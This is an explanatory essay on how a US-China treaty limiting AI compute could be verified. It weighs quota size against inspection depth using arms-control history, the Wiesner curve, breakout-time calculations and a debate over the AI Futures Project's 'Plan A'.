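# Trading inspection depth for quota size in a treaty limiting AI compute

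## What would a compute treaty limit, and what would inspectors have to check?

A compute treaty would be an agreement between states to limit the computing power they devote to artificial intelligence. "Compute" means both the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the calculation those chips perform. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or do work. The case for a treaty rests on risks that cross borders, such as AI systems that help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction or that escape human control. A government that limited its compute alone would still face those risks from abroad and would weaken its own AI industry. Each side therefore has to be able to check that the other complies, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working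 paper from the research organisation RAND, treats verification as crucial to any deal. Most of this literature focuses on the United States and China.

### Why chips

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names three inputs to AI progress: compute, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy and that take up almost no space. Chips are physical objects, and a large AI project needs thousands of them. Electricity is physical too, but it has so many other uses that accounting for it would intrude on much of the economy. This is partly why Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips.

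The supply of these chips also depends on very few companies. In *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI work), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) counted fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge chips. They would track chips rather than data centres, because only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres are likely to hold AI chips, and because engineers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

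Compute is only a proxy for what a state can do with AI. Researchers count it in H100-equivalents, so a chip with half the performance of an Nvidia H100 counts as 0.5. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A cap on chips would therefore allow a good deal of research to continue, and better algorithms would get more out of each permitted chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that any treaty could hold AI capabilities at a fixed level indefinitely, and see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI while governments prepare defences.

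### What a treaty can cap

A treaty can cap a state's total holdings, the size of any one cluster, or the computation used in any one training run. Total holdings are all the AI chips the state has, counted in H100-equivalents. A cluster is a set of chips that work together as one machine, and its size is usually measured by its speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A training run is measured by its total number of operations (FLOP), however long they take.

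A cap on cluster size slows a forbidden training run but doesn't prevent it. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At full speed, which real training never reaches, 10,000 H100s would pass a limit of 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days, and 1,000 would pass it in about four months. A cap on the size of each run doesn't limit how many permitted models a state trains at the same time or how many copies it uses. A cap on holdings limits all of this, though loosely.

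Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four set thresholds, and their strict limits on a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Two also forbid speeds above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly 10,000 or 100,000 H100s. The comparison has no entry for a limit on a country's total compute. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, also concentrated on oversized data centres and forbidden training runs. Yet a national total is the easiest limit to bargain over, because two states can agree to hold different amounts, while a cap on training runs would normally be the same for everyone.

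Suppose a treaty sets a quota of 600,000 H100-equivalents for state A and 200,000 for state B. A is the leader, the side with more compute when the two negotiate, and B is the weaker party. The ratio is the leader's quota divided by the weaker party's, which here is 3. Raising B's quota to 300,000 would lower the ratio to 2. Each quota is a ceiling, or upper limit, on what a state may hold. If A owns only 450,000, inspectors have to establish only that it has no more than 600,000, and A may prefer to keep the actual figure private. A treaty can also set ceilings on smaller things, such as 10,000 H100-equivalents at any one site.

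### What inspectors have to find out

A compute treaty could cap chip holdings or training runs. To enforce a cap on holdings, inspectors would have to count the declared chips, meaning those a party has reported, and search for undeclared ones, but they would not need to know what any chip computes. To enforce a cap on training runs, they would also have to check what the declared chips are doing. Under either cap, Baker and colleagues warn, a state that wants to cheat will choose the check it can evade most easily, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest part.

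Counting declared chips is relatively easy technically. Each state reports where its AI chips are and who owns them. Inspectors then visit, count a random sample against the register, and leave cameras so that nobody can move chips unseen between visits. Scher and Thiergart judged that a register would take less than a year and that inspections could begin at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of their work repeats that judgement and points to the START nuclear treaty as a model. The obstacle is political, since foreign inspectors have to enter the buildings.

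Chips could instead report their own location. A chip would respond to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each response would show roughly where it is. But each chip would sign its responses with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could use another device to impersonate the chip. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version secure against governments was at least two years away, and in March 2026 MIRI still listed better tamper-proofing as work to be done.

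Checking for undeclared chips is much harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of verification to fail first. Ownership records help somewhat. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. That figure is a very loose upper bound on the size of any hidden cluster.

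States can also monitor each other with their own satellites and intelligence services, which arms controllers call national technical means. Scher notes that nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START authorised such monitoring and forbade the parties to interfere with it. This monitoring detects only large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that are unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one open test, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all of the smaller ones in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on this single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that states don't hide their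 sites. If a state does, they cannot rule out that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 would go undetected. The stricter of the two speed limits above, about 10,000 H100s, is therefore near the smallest size satellites can find, and one draft agreement would monitor much smaller clusters, of just 16 H100s.

For these reasons Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement and put more weight on the chips' chain of custody, in which inspectors follow samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. If that works, inspectors need to search only for hidden chips that already existed when the parties signed. Insiders can help find these, because any large secret project would involve people who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its model GPT-4. Scher suggests following the example of the American securities regulator, which offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the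 penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues class whistleblower programmes as ready to use, and interviews as simple and well precedented, but they call the effectiveness of both unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Both methods will probably become less effective as AI systems take over engineering work from people.

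A suspicion is of little use unless inspectors can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, but no state has ever done so. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, argues that this is because one state must accuse another, which states avoid when the suspect has a powerful patron. It proposes triggering inspections automatically when power-grid or chip-export data show unusual readings.

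Checking what declared chips are doing has attracted the most inventive proposals but has the fewest finished tools. In most designs, the host declares its workloads, meaning the jobs its chips have run, and inspectors check that the declarations are true and account for nearly all the available chip time. Security features inside the chips could sign a record of each job, which would give inspectors the clearest view, but today's chips are not secure enough against a determined government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's features of this kind. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million flawed chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

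Separate devices avoid some of that trouble because engineers can fit them to chips already in use. Taps on the network cables can record traffic between chips, and power meters can show whether the chips draw more power than the declared jobs require. Inspectors can also re-run random parts of a declared job to check that the results match. All three methods have weaknesses. The strongest taps would require new versions of the hardware that connects the chips, and power readings are so imprecise that a small forbidden job could go unnoticed.

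Estimates of how soon verification could work have become somewhat more hopeful. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. In 2026 the blogger nacicankaya reported, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, that researchers mostly agreed on a minimum design, in which retrofitted devices and a separate checking cluster test the host's declarations. The most detailed version so far, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, is a working draft that asks readers to find its mistakes. In its design, network taps give the inspecting side only coded fingerprints of the traffic, and the host later opens a random sample inside a sealed environment on its own site. Some tools can check only one claim,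 so amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, asks governments and companies which claims matter most to them so that builders know what to work on.

### A scale of inspection depth

The methods differ in how much they let the other side see, which is their inspection depth. Five levels cover the range.

| Level | What the other side learns | Main methods | Readiness in 2026 |
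|---|---|---|---|
| 1. National total | One figure for all the chips a state holds | Declaration, compared with production, export and customs records | Usable now, with wide margins of error |
| 2. Sites | Where the chips are and how many each site has | Register of chips; satellites; chips that report their location | Register and satellites now; secure location reports need development |
| 3. Chips on site | The type and number of chips in a building, and whether anyone has moved or altered them | Counting by inspectors, cameras, seals | Usable now, if the host grants access |
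| 4. Activity | How hard the chips work, and whether they are training models or running them | Power meters; checks that connections are too slow for large training runs | Partly developed; hard to protect against a cheating state |
| 5. Workload content | Which model, code and data the chips used | Network taps, re-running of samples, records signed by the chips, code audits | Research and draft designs |

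Interviews and whistleblowers have no fixed place on this scale, since an engineer may know the number of chips in a hall or the details of the training code. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow scope that both sides agree on beforehand. Sensitivity rises most when inspectors move from checking what a state owns to checking how the state uses it, because records of use contain algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a rival could use directly. Some level 5 designs try to show inspectors whether a workload complies without revealing its content, either by replaying samples in a sealed facility or by using a mathematical proof that reveals nothing else.

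The inspection level a treaty needs depends on what it limits. Levels 1 to 3 can support a quota on total holdings. A cap on training runs needs at least level 4 and probably level 5, so treaties that limit what states own are the easiest to verify today.

### The trade

No treaty limiting AI compute is in force, and none of the U.S.-China understandings described here limits compute. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The dialogue came with a channel for reporting incidents, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures with no enforcement or verification. Presidents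 Trump and Xi later met in China and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the two sides left this out of their written statements.

Negotiators who went further would have to settle how much compute each state may hold and how deeply the other side may inspect it, and they could trade one for the other. A weaker party that dislikes inspection might accept level 3 where it had offered level 1, in return for a larger quota. A leader that wants deeper inspection might give up part of its lead in compute to get it. The same inspection may well harm one side more than the other in military, commercial or political terms, and extra compute can compensate for that difference without reducing it.

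## Why does the same inspection cost one side more than the other?

Inspection can harm a state that complies fully, because inspectors see more than what they came to check. Someone who counts chips in a military data centre also sees the guards, the power supply and perhaps the equipment next door. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a theory on this problem to explain why states so seldom agree to limit weapons when a limit would save both sides money. The usual answer is fear of cheating, but they find it incomplete. A state can prove its compliance by letting the other side look, so they also had to explain why states refuse to do so.

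### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

In their model, one state may arm secretly and another wants to prevent it. In each period the two divide something they both want. The first state can then pay a cost k for a chance λ of becoming better armed. If it tries and fails, the other state has a chance τ of noticing. A deal rewards the first state for staying as it is, and the reward stops once the other state catches it or sees the new weapons. The first state will comply only if

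δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off the state would be armed than caught and punished, and δ, a number just below 1, makes later payoffs count for less. S is what the deal saves by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, which is also the largest reward the other state can offer. The left-hand side is therefore the reward a cheater can expect to lose. With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, S = 1 and G = 5, the other state needs about a 20 per cent chance of noticing a failed attempt in each period. If G rises to 6, the chance must be about 31 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

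Satellites and spies sometimes meet the requirement on their own. Where they don't, the first state has to admit inspectors. Inspections raise τ, but they may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict by showing it where to strike or which weaknesses to build against. Past some level of access, it would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. The inspected state foresees this and refuses to allow that much access. Coe and Vaynman call this cap on access the security requirement. Suppose that level of access gives a 50 per cent chance of detection. Any chance of detection between 20 and 50 per cent would then support a deal. If that level of access gave only a 15 per cent chance, no deal would be possible, although both states would prefer a limit to an arms race.

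Without this side effect, a deal is always possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state can accept as much inspection as necessary without losing anything. In an extension where both states can arm and inspect, Coe and Vaynman show that no deal exists if the trade-off is too severe for either state. A treaty can therefore fail even when inspection would not harm one of the parties.

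The model counts only military losses. It also assumes that inspection can never help the inspected state, on the grounds that a state would already have published any information it would benefit from revealing.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing the inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded. The obstruction was worst at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the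 regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for the common claim that Saddam wanted Iran to think he was armed.

They also claim that the two sides would have avoided the war without the trade-off, which is harder to establish. Their evidence that full inspection was feasible is the Iraq Survey Group, which settled the question at modest cost, but it operated after the invasion, when the regime could no longer refuse. The case does show that refusing to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating when the inspecting state is hostile.

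Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit aircraft and armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and conscription let armies grow quickly, so limits on either would have required inspectors on the ground. Allied inspectors had already done this successfully in defeated Germany. France insisted on similar inspections and Britain resisted, largely because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Britain feared that if France saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

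In 1951 the CIA tried to work out whether the United States or the Soviet Union would gain more from mutual inspection, and found that it depended on what was inspected. It expected the United States to learn more about general conditions, because Soviet society was so closed. It expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily in atomic research, because Soviet intelligence in that field was still poor.

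Coe and Vaynman compare a later deal that failed with a similar one that succeeded. In 1964 the two governments discussed a missile freeze that would have required inspectors. Coe and Vaynman quote an American official who said the idea was no more acceptable to Washington than to Moscow. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two sides signed the SALT I agreements without inspections.

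The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections because satellites could easily miss mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but then considered what Soviet inspectors might see of American stealth aircraft, radar and factories. The CIA even recommended dropping inspections altogether. American engineers addressed this problem by designing an X-ray sensor for the gate of a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25. The sensor measured enough of each departing missile to tell the two apart without anyone opening the canister.

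Soviet leaders had also come to believe that the army's objections had more to do with hiding its own disorder than with protecting Soviet power. When the chief of the general staff warned in 1986 that inspectors would see "all that shame", the political leaders outvoted him. Better equipment reduced part of the burden of inspection on the Soviet side, and the military had exaggerated another part.

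### When civilian and military uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two properties of a technology largely determine how bad this trade-off is. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The second is what they call integration, or how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Inspecting a technology that a country uses everywhere reveals much more than inspecting one it keeps separate.

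Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies and the attempts to limit them. Nuclear material is hard to sort into civilian and military, but it has few uses, so states could accept intrusive inspections of reactors. Warships and combat aircraft have many uses but are easy to recognise, so states could rely on their own intelligence or on tightly restricted visits. The worst case is a technology that is hard to sort and also has many uses, which puts it in what they call a "dead zone". This group includes cyber weapons, drones, modern space technology, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. The only agreement they found in it was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

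Their explanation of SALT I differs from the one in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, although Vaynman worked on both. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell Soviet missiles from Soviet space rockets because the rockets had come to look different and use different launch sites. Better satellites had little to do with it. The two explanations are compatible, since a deal becomes easier when outsiders can see better or have clearer things to look at.

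Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because only access to a system's inner workings would show whether its purpose is military, and AI will spread through both armies and economies. They prefer limiting observable behaviour to limiting possession, though this means reacting only after the damage is done. Their argument against treaties on AI systems is strong, but it applies less well to chips. Their data exclude components such as microprocessors, though they think most of the technologies they left out would have the same two problems.

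A quota on all chips avoids one of the problems, because inspectors do not have to know whether a chip's use is military or civilian. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motorised vehicles, including civilian ones, and checked the ban from outside. The civilian loss would have been enormous. A compute quota has the same drawback in a milder form, since it also limits useful civilian AI. It does not solve the problem of integration, because inspectors would still have to enter commercial and military buildings.

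### What produces the gap

The transparency-cost gap is the difference between two parties' costs from the same inspection. If counting chips in both countries costs one party 5 units and the other 2, the gap is 3. For a compute treaty, the costs have to include commercial and political losses as well as military ones.

An inspection reveals less about a state that outsiders already watch closely. American companies publish accounts and announce their data centres, and a free press reports on them, so China could already estimate most of what it would learn from a declared total. During the Cold War, the United States believed that its openness put it at a disadvantage, which is partly why it kept asking for inspections and the Soviet Union kept refusing them.

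Closed political systems also lose more by letting inspectors in at all. Where the government controls the press and the army owns the relevant sites, inspectors may learn about corruption, economic trouble or divisions within the army, none of which the treaty concerns. According to a 1963 paper prepared for the American arms control agency, which Coe and Vaynman found in the archives, the Soviets also objected that inspectors would be an independent authority on their territory with the stated purpose of restricting what the government did.

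Inspection may hurt a weaker party by revealing that it is weaker than others think, as Britain feared in the 1930s. A compute inspection could show that a state has fewer working chips than its rivals believed, which would weaken its position in later negotiations. A state may also have reason to let rivals underestimate it. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) starts with China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, when it secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea while American commanders believed they faced about 70,000. Open mobilisation might have deterred the American advance but would have exposed the troops to air attack.

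In Slantchev's model, a state makes a demand, and an opponent that rejects it must decide whether to pay for extra forces before the fighting starts. If the extra forces cost a tenth of what is at stake, and cut a strong state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and a weak state's by 5, the opponent will pay for them only if it thinks the chance of facing a strong state is above one in three. A strong state may therefore make a modest demand, and accept a worse bargain, to keep that estimate low. This result explains why a strong state might hide its strength, but it doesn't support the idea that weak states gain by looking strong. The British case is better evidence for that. Together, the model and the British case suggest that a count of chips hurts a state most when its rivals have misjudged its strength in a way that helps it.

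Finally, the leading side has more trade secrets to lose. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the more widely an economy uses a technology, the more commercial secrets inspectors can find, which a rival can turn into economic and later military power. Chemical firms, fearing such losses, pressed for limits on inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, though they still saw a benefit in showing Moscow that they had no bomb.

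### Does China bear the higher cost?

Most discussion assumes that the same inspection burdens one side more than the other, and China's statements on nuclear weapons support this assumption. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and its officials argue that this promise makes secrecy necessary, because a small arsenal has to survive an attack before it can answer one. Shen Jian, its disarmament ambassador, made this argument in October 2024, according to China Daily. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, defended "a moderate ambiguity" about the size of China's forces, according to PLA Daily (2020). He said American "hostile policies" made the ambiguity necessary, according to Lo in the *South China Morning Post*.

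Chinese officials do not accept that their country is the less open one. In CGTN's *Fu Cong* (2020), Fu calls China's nuclear strategy and intentions the more transparent and predictable. China's recent white paper on arms control, its first in 20 years, takes the same position. According to Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, it treats openness about intentions and policies as the most important kind and says nuclear transparency must stay voluntary. University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era* goes further and finds that the document makes opacity a crucial part of deterrence. A compute treaty would instead make openness about capabilities compulsory.

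Beyond nuclear weapons, China has also resisted some American requests for openness about its space and cyber programmes (*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, 2019). The Chinese scholar Wu (2019) explained China's refusal to join talks with Washington and Moscow by stressing how much smaller its nuclear arsenal was. Clarke (2025) thinks China may consider arms control with the United States only once it has reached at least parity. If the same holds for compute, China would lose less from transparency as the ratio came down.

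It is uncertain how far the nuclear argument applies to AI compute. A hidden missile deters because an enemy cannot destroy it, whereas a data centre is not a deterrent of that kind. An enemy could still use a register of sites as a target list, but satellites already find the largest data centres. A count of chip types would probably harm China more, because it could reveal which restricted American chips China had obtained and so help Washington close the supply routes. Official statements about such harm are also bargaining positions, since a party that expects compensation for it, perhaps a larger quota, has reason to exaggerate. The Soviet army's objections show that a government can misjudge the harm even in private.

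The United States has been less open to inspection than its demands suggest. Coe and Vaynman report that during the Cold War it sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. In 1991 it opposed stronger monitoring of the biological weapons ban, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme.

In AI, the United States would be most exposed by inspections of what the chips are doing. If American companies have better algorithms, a rival that saw them would gain more than the Americans would learn in return. The loss would be larger under a quota, because the party with fewer chips has the most need of better algorithms. Chinese companies also have secrets, so inspections would expose both sides, though unequally, and the difference would shrink if Chinese companies caught up.

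The side with the higher costs therefore probably changes as inspection gets deeper. The table applies the five levels of inspection depth to the two countries. Its last column is a judgement, since nobody has measured these costs.

| Inspection depth | What China would lose | What the United States would lose | Who probably loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. National total | Ambiguity about how far behind it is | Little that rivals could not estimate | China |
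| 2. Sites | Secrecy of smaller and military sites | Secrecy of military sites | China |
| 3. Chips on site | Evidence of how it obtained restricted chips; control over who enters state facilities | Some details of commercial data centres | China |
| 4. Activity | Signs of when and where the state does sensitive work | Timing and size of leading companies' training runs | Unclear |
| 5. Workload content | Code and models, including those for internal security | The leading algorithms and model weights | United States, unless a design hides them |

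### What inspection design can change

Inspection design protects secrets best when they only happen to be near what inspectors need to see. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet factory is the clearest example. Other treaties restricted where inspectors could go or how long they could stay, and the 1987 missile treaty ended its inspections after a set period. In a compute treaty, these methods suit trade secrets well. A device that confirms the size of a training run without copying its code would remove most of an American company's fears, if engineers can make one that both governments trust.

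A neutral inspectorate could protect both sides by reporting only whether each one complies. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the trade-off in principle. In practice, each side has to believe that the inspectors are impartial and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated the inspectorate, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that.

Inspection design helps much less when the secret is the fact inspectors must verify. A state that gains from uncertainty about its total holdings loses some of that advantage once inspectors confirm the total, whatever procedure they use. A protocol also cannot do much about a government's objection to giving foreign officials rights on its territory, although cameras and sensors can replace some visits. It cannot change the inspecting state's hostility. Some of these burdens may still ease for political reasons, as they did in Moscow in 1986.

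Better inspection design can also widen the gap between the two sides' losses while reducing both. Suppose the United States would lose 7 units from workload inspections and China would lose 5. A device that hides code and weights might cut the American loss to 1 but the Chinese loss only to 4, because much of China's loss is political. A treaty would then be easier to reach, since each side would risk less. But the gap would grow from 2 to 3 and reverse, so China would now be the side asking for compensation.

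## Does a smaller quota need deeper inspection?

Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in the early 1960s that the fewer weapons a disarmament treaty leaves in place, the more thorough its inspection must be. Two states with thousands of missiles each can overlook a few hidden ones, because a few more would hardly change the outcome of a war. If each keeps only ten, a state that hides another ten has doubled its force. Arms controllers call the graph of this relationship the Wiesner curve. If the same relationship holds for compute, negotiators can't set quotas and inspection separately, because a smaller quota would require deeper inspection.

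### Small quotas make hidden chips matter more

If a party kept 50,000 undeclared chips, each equal to one H100, they would add 5 per cent to a quota of one million and 50 per cent to a quota of 100,000.

The effect on the balance between the parties can be larger still. Quotas of 600,000 and 200,000 chips give the leader a 3-to-1 advantage. If the weaker party hides 50,000 chips, the true ratio is 2.4 to 1, and the leader is still well ahead. If the treaty cuts both quotas by 90%, to 60,000 and 20,000, the official ratio is unchanged, but the same hidden stock puts the weaker party ahead, with 70,000 chips to the leader's 60,000. The weaker party has a similar worry, because a leader that hid 50,000 chips under the smaller quotas would have 5.5 times as many chips as the weaker party instead of 3 times.

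Smaller quotas also require inspectors to find smaller hidden stocks. If a government can tolerate a hidden stock of one-tenth of the quota, inspectors must be able to find 100,000 chips under a quota of a million, 10,000 under a quota of 100,000, and 1,000 under a quota of 10,000. Satellites can detect a single site only down to roughly 10,000 chips, and only if it isn't disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that supervising declared chips gets more expensive as quotas fall but doesn't fail in the same way, because inspectors can monitor each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole site. For compute, then, the Wiesner curve is probably steep around a quota of 100,000, where the hidden stock that matters becomes too small for satellites to see. A cheater could shift the steep part to larger quotas by spreading its chips over many small buildings, though it would then have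 trouble using them as one machine.

A hidden stock's size relative to the quota is only a rough measure of its danger. If training a dangerous model took ten million chips, 50,000 hidden ones would matter little under any quota. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this requirement to fall as algorithms improve, which would make a hidden stock more dangerous each year even if the quotas never changed. But chips also fail with age. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, a cheater cannot replace the failed ones, and the search for hidden stocks matters mainly when the treaty begins. A stock of 50,000 that lost 15 per cent a year would be down to about 22,000 after five years.

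### Large quotas leave more to redirect

A party with a large quota has less reason to hide chips, because it can break the treaty with those it has declared. Its breakout time is the time it would need to turn permitted compute to forbidden use. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

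The table shows this calculation for a forbidden training run of 10²⁷ operations, the loosest of the strict limits in published proposals. The calculation assumes that a party uses its whole quota for the run and that the chips reach a third of their full speed.

| Quota (H100-equivalents) | 50,000 hidden chips as a share of the quota | Time to finish the run with the quota alone | Time with 50,000 hidden chips added |
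|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5% | about 5 weeks | about 5 weeks |
| 100,000 | 50% | about 11 months | under 8 months |
| 10,000 | 500% | about 9.5 years | about 19 months |

The hidden chips save two days under the largest quota but almost eight years under the smallest, where they do most of the computing.

Inspectors have to notice the run, convince their governments and leave time for a response before the breakout time is up. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model is too late. With a quota of 100,000, visits every three months would probably be enough. With a quota of a million, a run could start and finish between visits, so inspectors would need a continuous view of what the chips are doing. That requires inspection at level 4 or 5 on the depth scale, where the tools are least ready.

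Whether a smaller quota needs deeper inspection depends on the kind of inspection. A small quota needs a wider search, including entry to buildings the host never declared, while a large quota needs a closer look at the declared chips. Raising both quotas would probably also shift some of the burden from China to the United States. China would face less searching, and American laboratories would face more monitoring unless inspectors had devices that hide the code.

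A treaty can lengthen breakout without cutting quotas by limiting the chips at each site. A site with 10,000 chips would need 9.5 years to finish the training run alone. This works only while developers find it hard to train one model across many sites. If a treaty limits how many chips each side holds but not how they are used, breakout in this sense cannot happen while the treaty lasts. The danger is that it collapses and each side is then free to use everything it has built.

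### The dispute over "dry tinder"

In 2026, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made an objection of this kind to Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China. Plan A would hold back progress in AI software from about 2030 while compute kept growing. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares the new compute to flammable structures that people build beside a fire they have only just stopped. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research faster.

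Davidson calculates from the plan's figures that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down, the explosion would run about 25 times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster in 2040. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also be publishing algorithms that the deal forbade them to use, and a defector could adopt all of these at once. More and more companies and countries would own enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion.

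The speeds are probably too high. A reader of a reposted copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that extra chips don't speed up some research, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. Davidson says that how much risk the extra compute adds depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. It adds little if an intelligence explosion was coming anyway and would almost certainly be fatal, but if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, the plan creates the danger it was meant to avoid.

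The AI Futures Project gives three reasons for letting compute grow. First, a secret project would benefit from most of the software progress that a deal allowed, whereas governments can guard chips. Second, extra compute lets developers choose AI designs that are safer but less efficient. Third, it makes hidden chips matter less, as Wiesner also argues. In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a secret Chinese programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while the world has about 200 million, so the secret share is 0.25 per cent. If the world had stopped at 20 million, the share would be 2.5 per cent.

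The project relies on a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction to deal with the breakout problem this growth creates. Each country would put its new data centres where the other's forces could easily reach them, and the chips would run only while the rival kept sending coded permission. A country that caught the other cheating would withhold permission and destroy the chips.

Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and destroy the chips within days, as they might have to, but he doubts even more that they would choose to. In nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would strike back. Under the plan, the side that had kept its promises would have to attack, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. The weaker party would have the least reason to do so. The plan's figures for 2040 give the United States 35 per cent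 of the world's compute and China 20 per cent. After the destruction, each would fall back on a protected reserve that matches its holdings before the deal, and these are split 80 to 8 in America's favour. By enforcing the treaty, China would go from about half of American compute to a tenth. Any treaty that offers the weaker party a generous quota in return for access has a version of this problem, because that party loses the most if the treaty ends.

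Davidson would instead begin by freezing hardware and letting software advance slowly. He admits that software leaks more easily to secret projects and that safe systems may be harder to build with less compute. He would still start there because governments that find they were too strict can switch on more chips, whereas correcting a limit that was too lax would mean destroying enormously valuable data centres. That reasoning holds even if his speed-up figures are far too high. But a freeze would place the treaty on the steep part of the Wiesner curve, where a few hidden chips matter more, so it would need a better search for undeclared sites than anyone can promise today.

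### What a random sample can find

For declared sites, inspectors can do well without going everywhere. Suppose a party declares 100 sites, five of them are in breach, and inspectors visit 20 at random. They miss every breach only if all five sites are among the 80 they don't visit. The chance of that is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

so the chance of visiting at least one site in breach is about 68 per cent. If they visit 40 sites, it rises to about 93 per cent. If only one site is in breach, 20 visits find it one time in five.

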